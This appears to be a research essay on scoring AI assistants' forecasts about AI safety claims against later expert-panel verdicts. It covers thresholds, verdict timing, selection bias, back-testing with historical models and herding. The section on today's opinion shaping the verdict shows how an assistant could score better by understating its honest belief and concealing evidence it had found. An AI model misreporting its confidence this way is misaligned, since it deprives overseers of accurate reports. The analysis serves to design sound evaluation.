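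Agreeing on evidence in advance matters because panellists can interpret the same facts differently. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* argued that the LEAP survey's description of slow AI progress by 2030 was already very ambitious. One of the survey's authors replied that some respondents thought AI had already reached that level. The response format can also change people's estimates. The same post cites an earlier survey in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, but one in 15 million when it asked for odds of one in some number and gave examples such as being struck by lightning. The laboratory should therefore fix the wording of the question and the response scale in 2026, and use both unchanged in 2032.

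Strict wording can produce odd results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked when the US, UK or EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Many people would say that the forecasters who expected an early restriction were essentially right. In such cases, a panel can score the claim as written and note separately whether its members think the wording failed to capture what mattered.

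### How many must agree, and on what

Miller rejects the idea that one dissenter can prevent a consensus. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but there is plainly a consensus that it does. Unanimity is also unlikely for statistical reasons. If 100 people each have a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is about 0.6%, while the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%.

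Similar arithmetic gives a workable threshold for a panel of fifteen. Suppose nine in ten experts in the field accept a claim and the laboratory draws its panel at random. All fifteen members will accept it only 21% of the time, but at least twelve will do so 94% of the time. If the field is evenly split, the chance that twelve or more members land on the same side is under 4%. A threshold of twelve would therefore detect most real agreement and seldom indicate agreement that doesn't exist. No threshold can protect against an error that the whole field shares.

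A threshold loses information, however. A claim with eleven yes votes is left without a verdict, just like a claim with seven. To keep this information, the laboratory should ask each member for a probability and take the average. The percentage of yes votes can overstate the members' confidence. If all fifteen think a claim is 60% likely to be true, all fifteen will vote yes, so the vote share will be 100% even though the average probability is 60%. The laboratory can still use the twelve-member rule to mark which claims count as settled.

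The protocol already has members write down their opinions before discussing the claim. The laboratory should also publish those opinions, with each member's reasons. The geneticists of 1956 could appear to agree because they issued a joint statement. If each had published a separate estimate of the safe dose, readers would have seen the disagreement. Publishing the reasons also lets critics respond to them, and lets readers see whether twelve members reached the same view for different reasons or all relied on one paper.

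The laboratory also has to decide whether anyone can reopen a verdict. If the developer can appeal whenever it likes, it will contest the verdicts that went against its assistant and ignore mistaken ones that helped it, so every correction will improve the assistant's record. A safer rule is to reopen either all verdicts or a random sample, and only on dates fixed in advance. Hanson's appeals markets use a later panel in a similar way. The laboratory should publish both the original and revised scores, because the difference shows how unstable the panel's opinion was.

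### Early and late verdicts

Suppose in 2026 the experts put the chance that the training method fails at 0.4, while the assistant says 0.8. A second assistant repeats the experts' figure. Over the next six years, the evidence gradually persuades the experts that the method fails.

| Date of verdict | Panel's average probability | Score for the assistant that said 0.8 | Score for the one that repeated 0.4 |
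|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.003 |
| 2029 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2032 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

If the verdict is taken after one year, an AI that repeats current expert opinion will look almost perfect. Repeating that opinion probably isn't difficult. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that alignment researchers were impressively accurate at predicting their own community's views on which research directions were promising. An AI system trained on their writing might do equally well.

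By 2032 the score is more informative but much less useful, because the developer will have retired the assistant years earlier and the laboratory will have had to decide on the training method long before that. A late score can still be evidence about how the developer builds its assistants if newer ones have inherited the old one's habits, though a different training process could have changed those habits completely. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends adding reciprocal scoring when feedback is this slow.

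One compromise is to take verdicts on the same claims after one, three and six years and publish all three sets. The one-year scores would mainly identify careless assistants. Once the first batch of claims reached six years, the laboratory could check how often the three-year verdicts had held. If nearly all of them had, it could rely on three-year verdicts for later batches of the same kind. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to collect similar repeated measurements. In 2026 it again asked its LEAP panel about AI's impact on society by 2040, which it had first asked about in the summer of 2025.

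Three years may be enough in a mature field, since the Cochrane reviewers and the liver specialists changed few of their conclusions over longer periods. Opinion about AI can move much faster. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. A year later, a similar survey put the date at 2047. A panel following the combined forecast would therefore have rejected a claim that machines will reach this point by 2050 if asked in 2022, and accepted it if asked in 2023. Field warns that results from a few years ago may no longer be valid, and mentions the release of ChatGPT as one event that changed researchers' minds.

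Opinion about alignment research may have shifted as well. In the earlier survey that *Key takeaways* describes, researchers generally doubted that the field was on track to solve alignment, whereas attendees at the 2026 conference were divided about how well it was going. These were different groups answering different questions, so the apparent change could simply reflect who took part. Measuring how quickly opinion is moving would require asking the same panel the same question repeatedly.

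### The bias from scoring only settled claims

Waiting for agreement creates another problem, because experts agree on some kinds of claim sooner than others. Suppose the assistant gives each of 100 claims an 80% chance of being true, and 80 of them are. Half are easy to investigate, and the panel settles all of these correctly, finding 95% of them true. The other half are hard to investigate and stay open, and 65% of them are true.

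| Claims | Share that are true | Average Brier score for saying 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easy claims, settled | 95% | 0.07 |
| 50 hard claims, still open | 65% | 0.25 |
| All 100 | 80% | 0.16 |

The assistant is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but the laboratory sees only the first row. There the assistant looks underconfident, because its stated confidence was 80% and it was right 95% of the time. Its Brier score on that row is also less than half its score over the whole set.

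If the developer responded by training the assistant to say 95%, its score would improve from 0.07 to 0.05 on the easy claims but worsen from 0.25 to 0.32 on the hard ones. Nobody would notice the decline because the hard claims have no verdicts, and those are probably the claims where the laboratory most needs advice. An assistant that could tell the two groups apart, and said 95% for easy claims and 65% for hard ones, would avoid this problem, but the settled claims alone wouldn't show whether it could.

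The bias can also arise because one clear demonstration can prove that a safety method failed, while no number of passed tests can prove that it will always work. Suppose the assistant gives each of 100 methods a 50% chance of failing, and 50 do fail. If the panel settles 45 of the failures and only 15 of the successes, 75% of the settled claims will be failures. The assistant would again look underconfident, and training on that record would make it too pessimistic about methods that work.

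The simplest protection is to report the open claims alongside the settled ones. In the first example, an average of 47.5 of the 50 settled claims are true, so between 47.5% and 97.5% of all 100 could be true, depending on the other 50. That range includes 80%, so the record doesn't show that the assistant is underconfident. The laboratory could narrow the range by choosing ten of the open claims at random and paying for the experiments or extended study needed to settle them.

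Another option is to score the open claims against the panel's average probability. If that average is 0.65 for the hard claims, the average verdict over all 100 is 0.8 and the assistant no longer looks underconfident, provided the panel is well calibrated. But these scores aren't directly comparable with scores on settled claims, because the assistant would seem to do far better on the open ones. A forecast of 0.8 scores only 0.02 against a panel probability of 0.65. If the claim were eventually settled, and 0.65 was the right probability, the same forecast would score 0.25 on average, because the uncertainty term from the earlier proof adds 0.65 × 0.35. This extra term depends only on the panel, so it disappears when the laboratory subtracts the assistant's score from that of the 2026 experts on the same claim. This is another reason to judge the assistant by how much it improves on the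 experts.

### Forecasts scored after decades

The scheme also assumes that forecasts made years ahead show enough skill to be worth scoring. The best evidence comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, asked small groups of specialists and well-educated generalists which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change or regions secede in 40 cases. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. The table compares the groups' Brier scores with those of a forecaster who always predicted no change.

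| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: generalists | Nuclear: "no change" | Borders: specialists | Borders: generalists | Borders: "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Forecasts became less accurate with time but still had some value. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare and test weapons, and 9% to the ones that didn't. Knowing the subject helped people forecast the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes in borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this may be because bomb engineering follows well-understood principles, while no comparable theory explains why borders move. Claims about AI safety vary in the same way. Researchers may understand a monitoring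 tool well enough to say when it will break, but nobody has a tested theory of what goals a more capable model will have.

The low scores partly reflect easy questions. Most countries never seek nuclear weapons, so someone who always said "no change" scored 0.12 at worst, and 65% of forecasts were zero. Many claims about safety methods are closer to even odds, where the same skill would produce much higher scores. The study was also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". AI research has been more turbulent, so a six-year forecast about it may be harder than a 25-year forecast of which countries will have nuclear weapons.

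Even these questions needed some judgment to score. The researchers had to decide whether the border between China and India had changed, and counting it as a change raised the 25-year border scores from 0.15 to 0.17. The effect was small because most outcomes were public events that nobody disputed. A panel's opinion about a safety method would be far easier to dispute.

### Which claims suit the scheme

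Delayed consensus scoring works best on specific claims for which new evidence can arrive within a few years. The disputed claim about interpretability tools is too broad as CaML worded it, but a laboratory could test a narrower version within a year or two. One team would train a set of models, some of them with a fault, and try to hide the faults from a named list of tools. A second team would search for the faults without knowing which models had them. The narrower claim might be that the second team will miss more than half of the faults.

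*Understanding AI from the Inside* asks whether researchers could detect deception or dangerous capabilities just as well without interpretability. A similar contest could settle this by having two teams examine the same models, with only one team allowed to look inside them.

For claims this narrow, the laboratory can score the assistant against the result and hardly needs a panel. The panel becomes useful when experiments provide evidence about a claim but don't settle it. For example, if the second team misses most of the faults, experts still have to judge whether a fault that a model developed by itself would be equally hard to catch. Several kinds of experiment could inform that judgment over the following years, which would give the panel the varied evidence that Miller asks for.

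Later expert consensus is a poor standard for claims that depend on values. Whether alignment research is "on track" depends partly on how much risk a person will accept, so two panellists could agree on every fact and still answer differently. Consensus is no better a standard for conceptual questions, such as whether an AI system is conscious, for the reasons already given.

The scheme works worst for rare catastrophes, because one outcome can't show which forecasters estimated the risk better. In 1997 Tetlock's nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the generalists at 13%. No nuclear weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. If there had been a nuclear war by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 on the 10- and 25-year forecasts against 0.73 for the generalists.

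The same difficulty applies to AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The second estimate is more than ten times the first, and that difference could matter a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, the Brier score for either forecast will be 0.0001 or less.

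## How do AI models fare on questions where the consensus later changed?

Most of the evidence again comes from medicine. The medical literature used to train a language model often includes both an old consensus and the one that replaced it, so researchers can test which one the model repeats. Such a test doesn't show whether the model could have predicted the change, which delayed consensus scoring would reward. Testing that requires a model whose training text ends before the experts changed their minds.

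### Old verdicts and new ones

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) turned 16,501 Cochrane reviews into questions, each with one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict changed on 512 of them (33%), which make up the MedChangeQA dataset. In 2011, for example, reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2019 they concluded that the drugs may help a little.

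| Verdict | Questions with this as the earlier verdict | Questions with this as the latest verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 152 | 221 |
| Refuted | 123 | 131 |
| Not enough information | 237 | 160 |

Earlier reviews gave a definite verdict on 275 questions, and 160 of those became "not enough information". On the other 115, reviewers must have reversed the verdict outright, from supported to refuted or the other way around. That is about 7% of the 1,535 questions, which is much closer to the reversal rates in other studies of Cochrane reviews than 33% is.

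Vladika and colleagues tested eight models on the 512 questions. The models were released between August 2023 and January 2025, and all are much weaker than today's best. They gave the outdated verdict between 32% and 41% of the time. This is weak evidence that they relied on old knowledge, since a model choosing at random would give the outdated verdict a third of the time. A model that always answered "not enough information" would give it 46% of the time, so a high rate can reflect caution rather than outdated knowledge.

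Other results from the study are more convincing. On the full set of questions, the models' average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. The researchers read the models' explanations and found that outdated references were the most common reason for wrong answers. Most of the new verdicts appeared before the models' training text ended in 2023, so the models could have learned them. Vladika and colleagues suggest that older reviews have had more time to spread across the web and so appear more often in training text.

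*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) separated outdated answers from ordinary mistakes. Each of the 721 questions in its test, TempoMed-Bench, offers the current recommendation from a medical guideline, an outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15% and one of the two wrong answers 3%, so most of its mistakes were answers that had once been correct.

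The models' accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines instead of dropping sharply at the date their training text ended. A model can therefore repeat an outdated view years after experts have abandoned it. This matters for delayed consensus scoring because an assistant that mistakes five-year-old expert opinion for current opinion starts its forecast of the next verdict from the wrong place.

### Revisions that a model can read

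A developer can give a model the latest guidance to read. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 changes to clinical recommendations. Each of 14 models received the old recommendation along with evidence from the updated guideline. A separate model judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included everything important in the revision.

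| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Applied the revision in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

All 14 models recognised revisions more often than they fully applied them. The gap was 20 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, and up to 37 points for the others. Many of the incomplete answers only left out a detail, such as which patients the advice covers, so the gap overstates how often models gave the old advice. But when two doctors examined 300 answers, chosen to include many problem cases, they found that 144 applied the revision incompletely and judged 61 of those clinically wrong.

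Zeng and colleagues looked most closely at a small model, Qwen3-4B. It kept outdated content in 3% of its answers when the guideline had added a new recommendation, but in 11% when the guideline had changed how strong or certain a recommendation was. The second kind of revision is the closest to a change in probability. An assistant might read that experts have become less sure of a safety method and still describe it as confidently as before.

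### Judging the strength of evidence

An assistant that could distinguish strong evidence from weak would have some basis for predicting which accepted claims will last. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested 22 open models for this ability using 20,611 medical claims, each with one of four grades for the strength of its evidence. Tayebi Arasteh trained a simple classifier to predict a claim's grade from the numbers a model computes as it processes the claim.

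The classifier's median AUROC was 71.8, compared with 50 for guessing. This means that, given one random claim with a certain grade and another without it, the classifier would pick the one with that grade about 72% of the time, averaged over the four grades. But when Tayebi Arasteh asked the models to state the grade, their median accuracy was 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The classifier got 47% right using the same models' internal numbers.

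A further test makes it unlikely that the models judge evidence well but fail to report it. A classifier that saw only the words of each claim did better, with an AUROC of 78.9, and adding the internal numbers didn't improve it for any model. The internal signal therefore came largely from the claims' wording. A classifier trained on claims from two grading systems also did no better than chance on claims from a third.

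The test's design may partly explain the poor stated grades. About 96% of the graded claims came from single trials that Tayebi Arasteh had ranked against one another using an automatic quality score. A model could hardly predict a trial's rank from a one-sentence claim.

The collection also included 395 of the medical reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues catalogued, labelled as false claims that had seemed well supported. Comparing these with true claims could have tested whether a model can identify which strong-looking claims will fail. But all the true claims with the highest grade came from a different source and were written in a different style, so a classifier could separate the two groups by style alone. Tayebi Arasteh therefore excluded this comparison.

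*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) asked models directly for probabilities. Each question gives results from related experiments and asks how likely a biological hypothesis is, such as that a drug makes a gene less active in a certain kind of cancer cell. The answer comes from a real experiment that the model hasn't been shown. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol usually ranked true hypotheses above false ones, with AUROCs of about 75 and 74 out of 100. But their probabilities were generally too low, and their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

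Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model using proper scoring rules, and the best version scored 0.177. When they trained it on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities stayed at about the right level, but it largely lost the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. A laboratory that trained its assistant on claims that can be checked quickly could have the same problem on claims about future AI systems.

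### Back-testing with old text

Back-testing means testing a forecasting method on past events as if they were still in the future. For delayed consensus scoring, researchers would take a model trained only on text written before a certain date, ask it for the probability of a claim that was then in dispute, and score the answer against what experts later concluded. This could quickly give them results that would otherwise take forty years.

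Telling a modern model to pretend it is 1914 doesn't work well. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that up to 20% of the answers contained disclaimers such as "I am not familiar with x as of 1914". It concludes that only training a model from scratch on old text is guaranteed to avoid anachronism. In Guan and colleagues' tests, models asked what an older guideline had recommended were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidance.

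The largest such model described so far is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how surprising it found each one. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and the measure is

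surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length of the text in bytes.

Each extra bit of total surprise halves the probability the model gave the text. If two 100-byte descriptions score 1.0 and 1.1 bits per byte, the second has 10 more bits of surprise, so the model rated it about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times less probable.

Talkie's average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This suggests the cutoff works, since later events are unfamiliar to the model. The rise doesn't show what probability talkie would have given those events. A description can be surprising because it uses a new word, such as "transistor", even if someone in 1930 might have expected the invention itself.

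### What leaks into old text

A back-test fails if the model's training text describes the outcome. An earlier version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and listed his New Deal laws. The current version also contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues explain that modern text can get into the training data when a document is misdated or a later editor has added an introduction or footnotes. They also used modern Claude models to train talkie to converse, and acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour.

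Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) tried to prevent such leaks in TypewriterLM, a model about half talkie's size and trained on text from 1700 to 1913. They limited its training answers almost entirely to words that appear in the old source texts. They then tested several historical models on 1,744 events. The figures below use the more lenient of their two standards, which doesn't require the correct year.

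| Model | Text ends | Knew events before that date | Knew events after that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, conversational version | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, best version for later events excluded | 1913 | 20.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

Luo and colleagues made two conversational versions of TypewriterLM. The table shows the one that leaked less. The other gave correct answers about 20.3% of the earlier events and 0.6% of the later ones.

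The leaks look small partly because the models recall so little. Talkie recalled only about half of the events its training data should have covered, and about nine of the 1,025 it should have excluded. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to later volumes of publications that the library catalogue had dated by their first year of publication. They warn that leaks will probably be harder to prevent in larger models.

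Even a rare leak of later knowledge could spoil a test on a famous scientific reversal. For example, a modern introduction to an old geology book might well mention that Wegener turned out to be right about continental drift. A general test of historical events would be unlikely to catch this.

### Asking old models about disputed science

Talkie's training text ends in 1930, when most geologists rejected Wegener's theory of continental drift. Researchers could ask it for the probability that continents move and score the answer against the 1970 consensus that they do. Nobody appears to have published such a test, for talkie or any similar model.

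The nearest attempt, *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026), concerns an older dispute. It describes a very small model trained on texts that placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model occasionally produced statements about the Earth moving, but it couldn't keep up an explanation over several sentences, and the paper concludes that it didn't reason its way towards a Sun-centred system. The experiment didn't measure the model's confidence.

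Talkie has a Brier score, but for a different task. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much probability models gave to answers from texts of 1831 to 1930, compared with answers that were wrong or out of period. Talkie scored 0.157, slightly better than a much larger modern model at 0.161. This task rewards a model for writing what people of the time would have written, so on continental drift, a model could do well by repeating the geologists who were wrong.

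The same difficulty affects attempts to infer a model's beliefs from the probability it gives to a sentence. If talkie gives a higher probability to "the continents are fixed" than to "the continents move", that may only mean that writers before 1931 said the first more often. Researchers would have to train the model to state probabilities without using examples that reveal later discoveries.

### Models with a recent cutoff

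Modern models are much more capable, and researchers can test them on events that happened after their training text ended. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models this way on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The models were asked whether a described result would appear by a certain date. Some descriptions were of real results and others were altered versions. GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. All six models were overconfident, and the gap between their confidence and their accuracy averaged between 16 and 31 percentage points.

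The yes-or-no questions behind these poor scores may test whether a model can spot a small change in the description of a result more than whether it can foresee the result. GPT-5.4 was right only about 50% of the time even on advances from before its cutoff, which it could have read about. The models did better at choosing which of four methods would lead to an advance, with GPT-5.4 right 79% of the time. All of these models are also older than the current best ones.

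Models can score well when the outcome is simpler. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested how well they could predict whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had Brier scores between 0.10 and 0.13, compared with 0.19 for always giving the average completion rate. DeepSeek's model scored 0.22, largely because it answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. The researchers repeated the question for some trials, and the model's answer switched between 0% and 100% on about a fifth of them. This is a good reason to average repeated answers, as the protocol does. But whether a trial finishes is a matter of record, so predicting it doesn't require judging what experts will come to believe.

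Wu and colleagues have also begun recording forecasts of events that haven't happened yet, in a collection called a Time Capsule. One question was when an AI system would reach 83% on a test of computer use. A system did so in May 2026, earlier than every model had predicted. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) also recommends fixing forecasts before the papers that will decide them appear. The Time Capsule comes close to the first half of delayed consensus scoring, but it doesn't need a panel's verdict because an authoritative source can confirm the outcomes.

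### Choosing questions for a fair back-test

None of these studies scored confidence recorded in advance against a later expert consensus. A back-test could come close, but choosing its questions with hindsight would be a mistake. If researchers tested models only on famous reversals, where experts accepted a claim and later rejected it, a model that gave low confidence to every accepted claim would score very well. The table compares such a model with one that gives high confidence to every accepted claim, assuming that experts eventually reject 8% of the claims they accept.

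| Probability given to every accepted claim | Average Brier score on reversed claims only | Average Brier score on all accepted claims |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.07 |

The test therefore has to include claims whose verdict stayed the same, in their true proportion. MedChangeQA alone is not enough because it contains only questions whose verdict changed, but it was drawn from a set of 1,535 questions that includes 1,023 whose verdict did not. Luo and colleagues mention families of models, built mainly for financial research, with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. Researchers could ask a model with a 2010 cutoff about reviews published by 2010 and score its probabilities against the latest verdicts.

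The largest of those yearly models has only 4 billion parameters, less than a third of talkie's size, so a poor result would be weak evidence about a current assistant. But the strongest models were trained on text so recent that experts have had little time since to change their minds. GPT-5.4's training text ends in August 2025, nine months before OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture, so researchers could still ask it how likely the conjecture was to be true. They would need many more reversals from the same short period to tell whether its confidence was reliable.

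## Does the scheme push an AI towards prevailing opinion?

Most claims that experts accept stay accepted, so an assistant can usually predict later expert opinion well by agreeing with current opinion. Training on later verdicts could therefore teach it to herd, repeating the prevailing view and leaving out its private evidence. People herd for several reasons, and scoring against later consensus protects against some of them better than others.

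### Following earlier choices

Herding can start among people who reason well and only want to be right. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this happens. In an information cascade, people decide one after another, and each sees what the earlier people chose but not why. Eventually, each person's best choice is to copy those who went before.

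Suppose researchers announce one after another whether a training method works or fails, and both are equally likely at the outset. Each has run one private experiment with a two-in-three chance of giving the right answer. The first researcher's experiment suggests failure, so she announces "fails". The second gets the same result and agrees. The third researcher's experiment suggests that the method works, but she can infer that the first two suggested failure. The odds are still two to one in favour of failure, so she also announces "fails". The fourth researcher learns nothing from her announcement, because she would have said the same whatever her experiment showed. He and everyone after him are therefore in the same position she was in, so a hundred researchers can agree on the basis of two experiments.

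Agreement produced by a cascade is often wrong. If researchers go by their own experiment when the evidence is evenly balanced, a cascade starts once the earlier results are balanced and the next two researchers get the same result. When each experiment has a two-in-three chance of being right, two right results are four times as likely as two wrong ones, so one cascade in five settles on the wrong answer. A panel that pooled a hundred such experiments would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

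A probability gives others more information than a yes-or-no announcement. If the third researcher had said "67%", the fourth would have known that the third's own experiment pointed the other way, since otherwise she would have said 89%. Delayed consensus scoring has an advantage here, because the assistant reports a probability and the panel's members write theirs down before they talk. Neither precaution helps if a cascade has run through the published literature before the panel meets. But one careful study with public data may overturn a consensus that rests on only two experiments, and an assistant that recognises this has a reason to forecast a reversal.

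### Looking well informed

People also herd to protect their reputations. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued in 1990 that managers may copy one another's investments because others are judging their ability. Well-informed managers tend to see the same things, so a mistake makes a manager look less incompetent, and more unlucky, if everyone else made it too. Hanson writes that some of Wegener's contemporaries probably found continental drift plausible but decided that saying so would be bad for their careers.

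In 2006, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen analysed professional forecasters who want to seem well informed. A forecast far from the general expectation is more likely to have come from poor information, so if clients take forecasts at face value, these forecasters gain by moving their forecasts towards that expectation. Clients who understand this will stop taking forecasts at face value, and forecasters then convey less than they know.

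The Brier score doesn't itself push an AI towards prevailing opinion, because it depends only on the AI's reported confidence and the later verdict. But developers won't wait six years for the verdict before deciding which assistants to keep. Customers and paid raters will judge sooner whether an assistant sounds competent, partly by what experts believe now. If an assistant says 80% when experts say 30%, the developer may replace it long before a verdict shows that it was right. The scheme can't remove that pressure, because it comes from judgments made outside the scheme.

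### When today's opinion shapes the verdict

The score itself can also create an incentive to herd, if present opinion affects the verdict. Suppose experts give a 30% chance that the laboratory's new training method will fail on more capable models. The assistant has found a flaw they don't know about, and this evidence is four times as likely to turn up if the method will fail as if it won't. The experts' 30% is odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by four gives 12 to 7, so the assistant should put the probability of failure at 12/19, or about 63%.

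If the experts are certain to learn the truth by 2032, the assistant does best to report its actual belief, 63%. Now suppose there is an even chance that they never take account of the new evidence and reject the claim whether or not it is true. The panel then upholds the claim only if it is true and the experts have followed the evidence, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.63, or about 32%. This is the earlier formula *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* with *s* = 0.5 and *f* = 0. An assistant that reports 63% can expect a Brier score of 0.32, while one that reports 32% can expect 0.22. The laboratory would see almost the same figure as the experts' 30% and conclude that the assistant had found nothing.

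Delaying the scoring weakens the push towards prevailing opinion only to the extent that experts respond to evidence. The table shows the confidence level that would give the assistant the best expected score, assuming that the experts reject the claim until they take in the evidence and have a fixed chance of doing so each year.

| Wait before the verdict | Best report if the chance is 10% a year | Best report if the chance is 40% a year |
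|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6% | 25% |
| 6 years | 30% | 60% |
| 20 years | 55% | 63% |

In a field where expert opinion responds quickly to evidence, waiting six years to score the assistant is nearly enough to make honest reporting its best strategy. In a slow field, the assistant would still score best after the same wait by repeating what experts already say. If nobody is working on the question, even a century's delay makes no difference.

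The laboratory can recover some of the lost information by asking the experts the same question it asks the assistant. Their 30% is a belief about the method. If they too expect an even chance of rejection regardless of the evidence, their forecast of the verdict should be only 15%. The assistant's forecast of 32% is about twice that, so comparing the two forecasts reveals its private evidence.

### How accepted values influenced physicists

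The example assumes that good evidence arrives and experts either follow it or don't. But in physics, the accepted view has sometimes influenced the evidence itself. In 1915, Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a ratio describing the electron's magnetism. Their theory led them to expect 1, and they got 1.02. The correct value is about 2. The American physicist Samuel Barnett had strong evidence of his own, having independently obtained 2.0 and 2.3. According to Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, he repeated his experiments after hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

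In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared successive estimates of physical constants. If the stated uncertainties had been right, about 2% of new results should have fallen more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old ones. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, put the actual share at about 10% to 40%.

Overconfidence alone could explain those surprises. Measurements that agree too well are better evidence of herding. Henrion and Fischhoff found such agreement in comparisons between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, which should have given a ratio of exactly one. According to Jeng, given the physicists' own error margins, results this close to one would occur by chance only once in 200 times.

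Measurements of the speed of light also clustered around one value, then jumped to another in the late 1940s. Isaac (2022) traces this jump in *Escape from Zanzibar*.

| Measurement | Speed of light, in km per second |
|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 ± 9 |
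| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 ± 2 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence on the speed of light and recommended a value of 299,776 km/s, give or take 4. The value adopted in 1957 was 299,792.5, about four times his stated margin away. That year Birge noted that eight early results, by six investigators using four different methods, had agreed with one another twice as well as their error margins implied. He thought this was because a new apparatus has many faults and at first gives results far from the accepted value, and the investigator looks for faults only until the result comes close to that value.

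Suppose a forecaster in 1935 had given a 60% chance that light travels faster than 299,785 km per second. A panel in 1942 would have rejected the claim and scored the forecast 0.36, while a panel in 1957 would have accepted the claim and scored it 0.16. The seven years to 1942 brought more measurements but little independent evidence. The 1942 consensus would also have nearly met Miller's demand for varied evidence, because several methods agreed. A panel therefore needs to know how researchers decided when to stop looking for errors, as well as how many methods they used.

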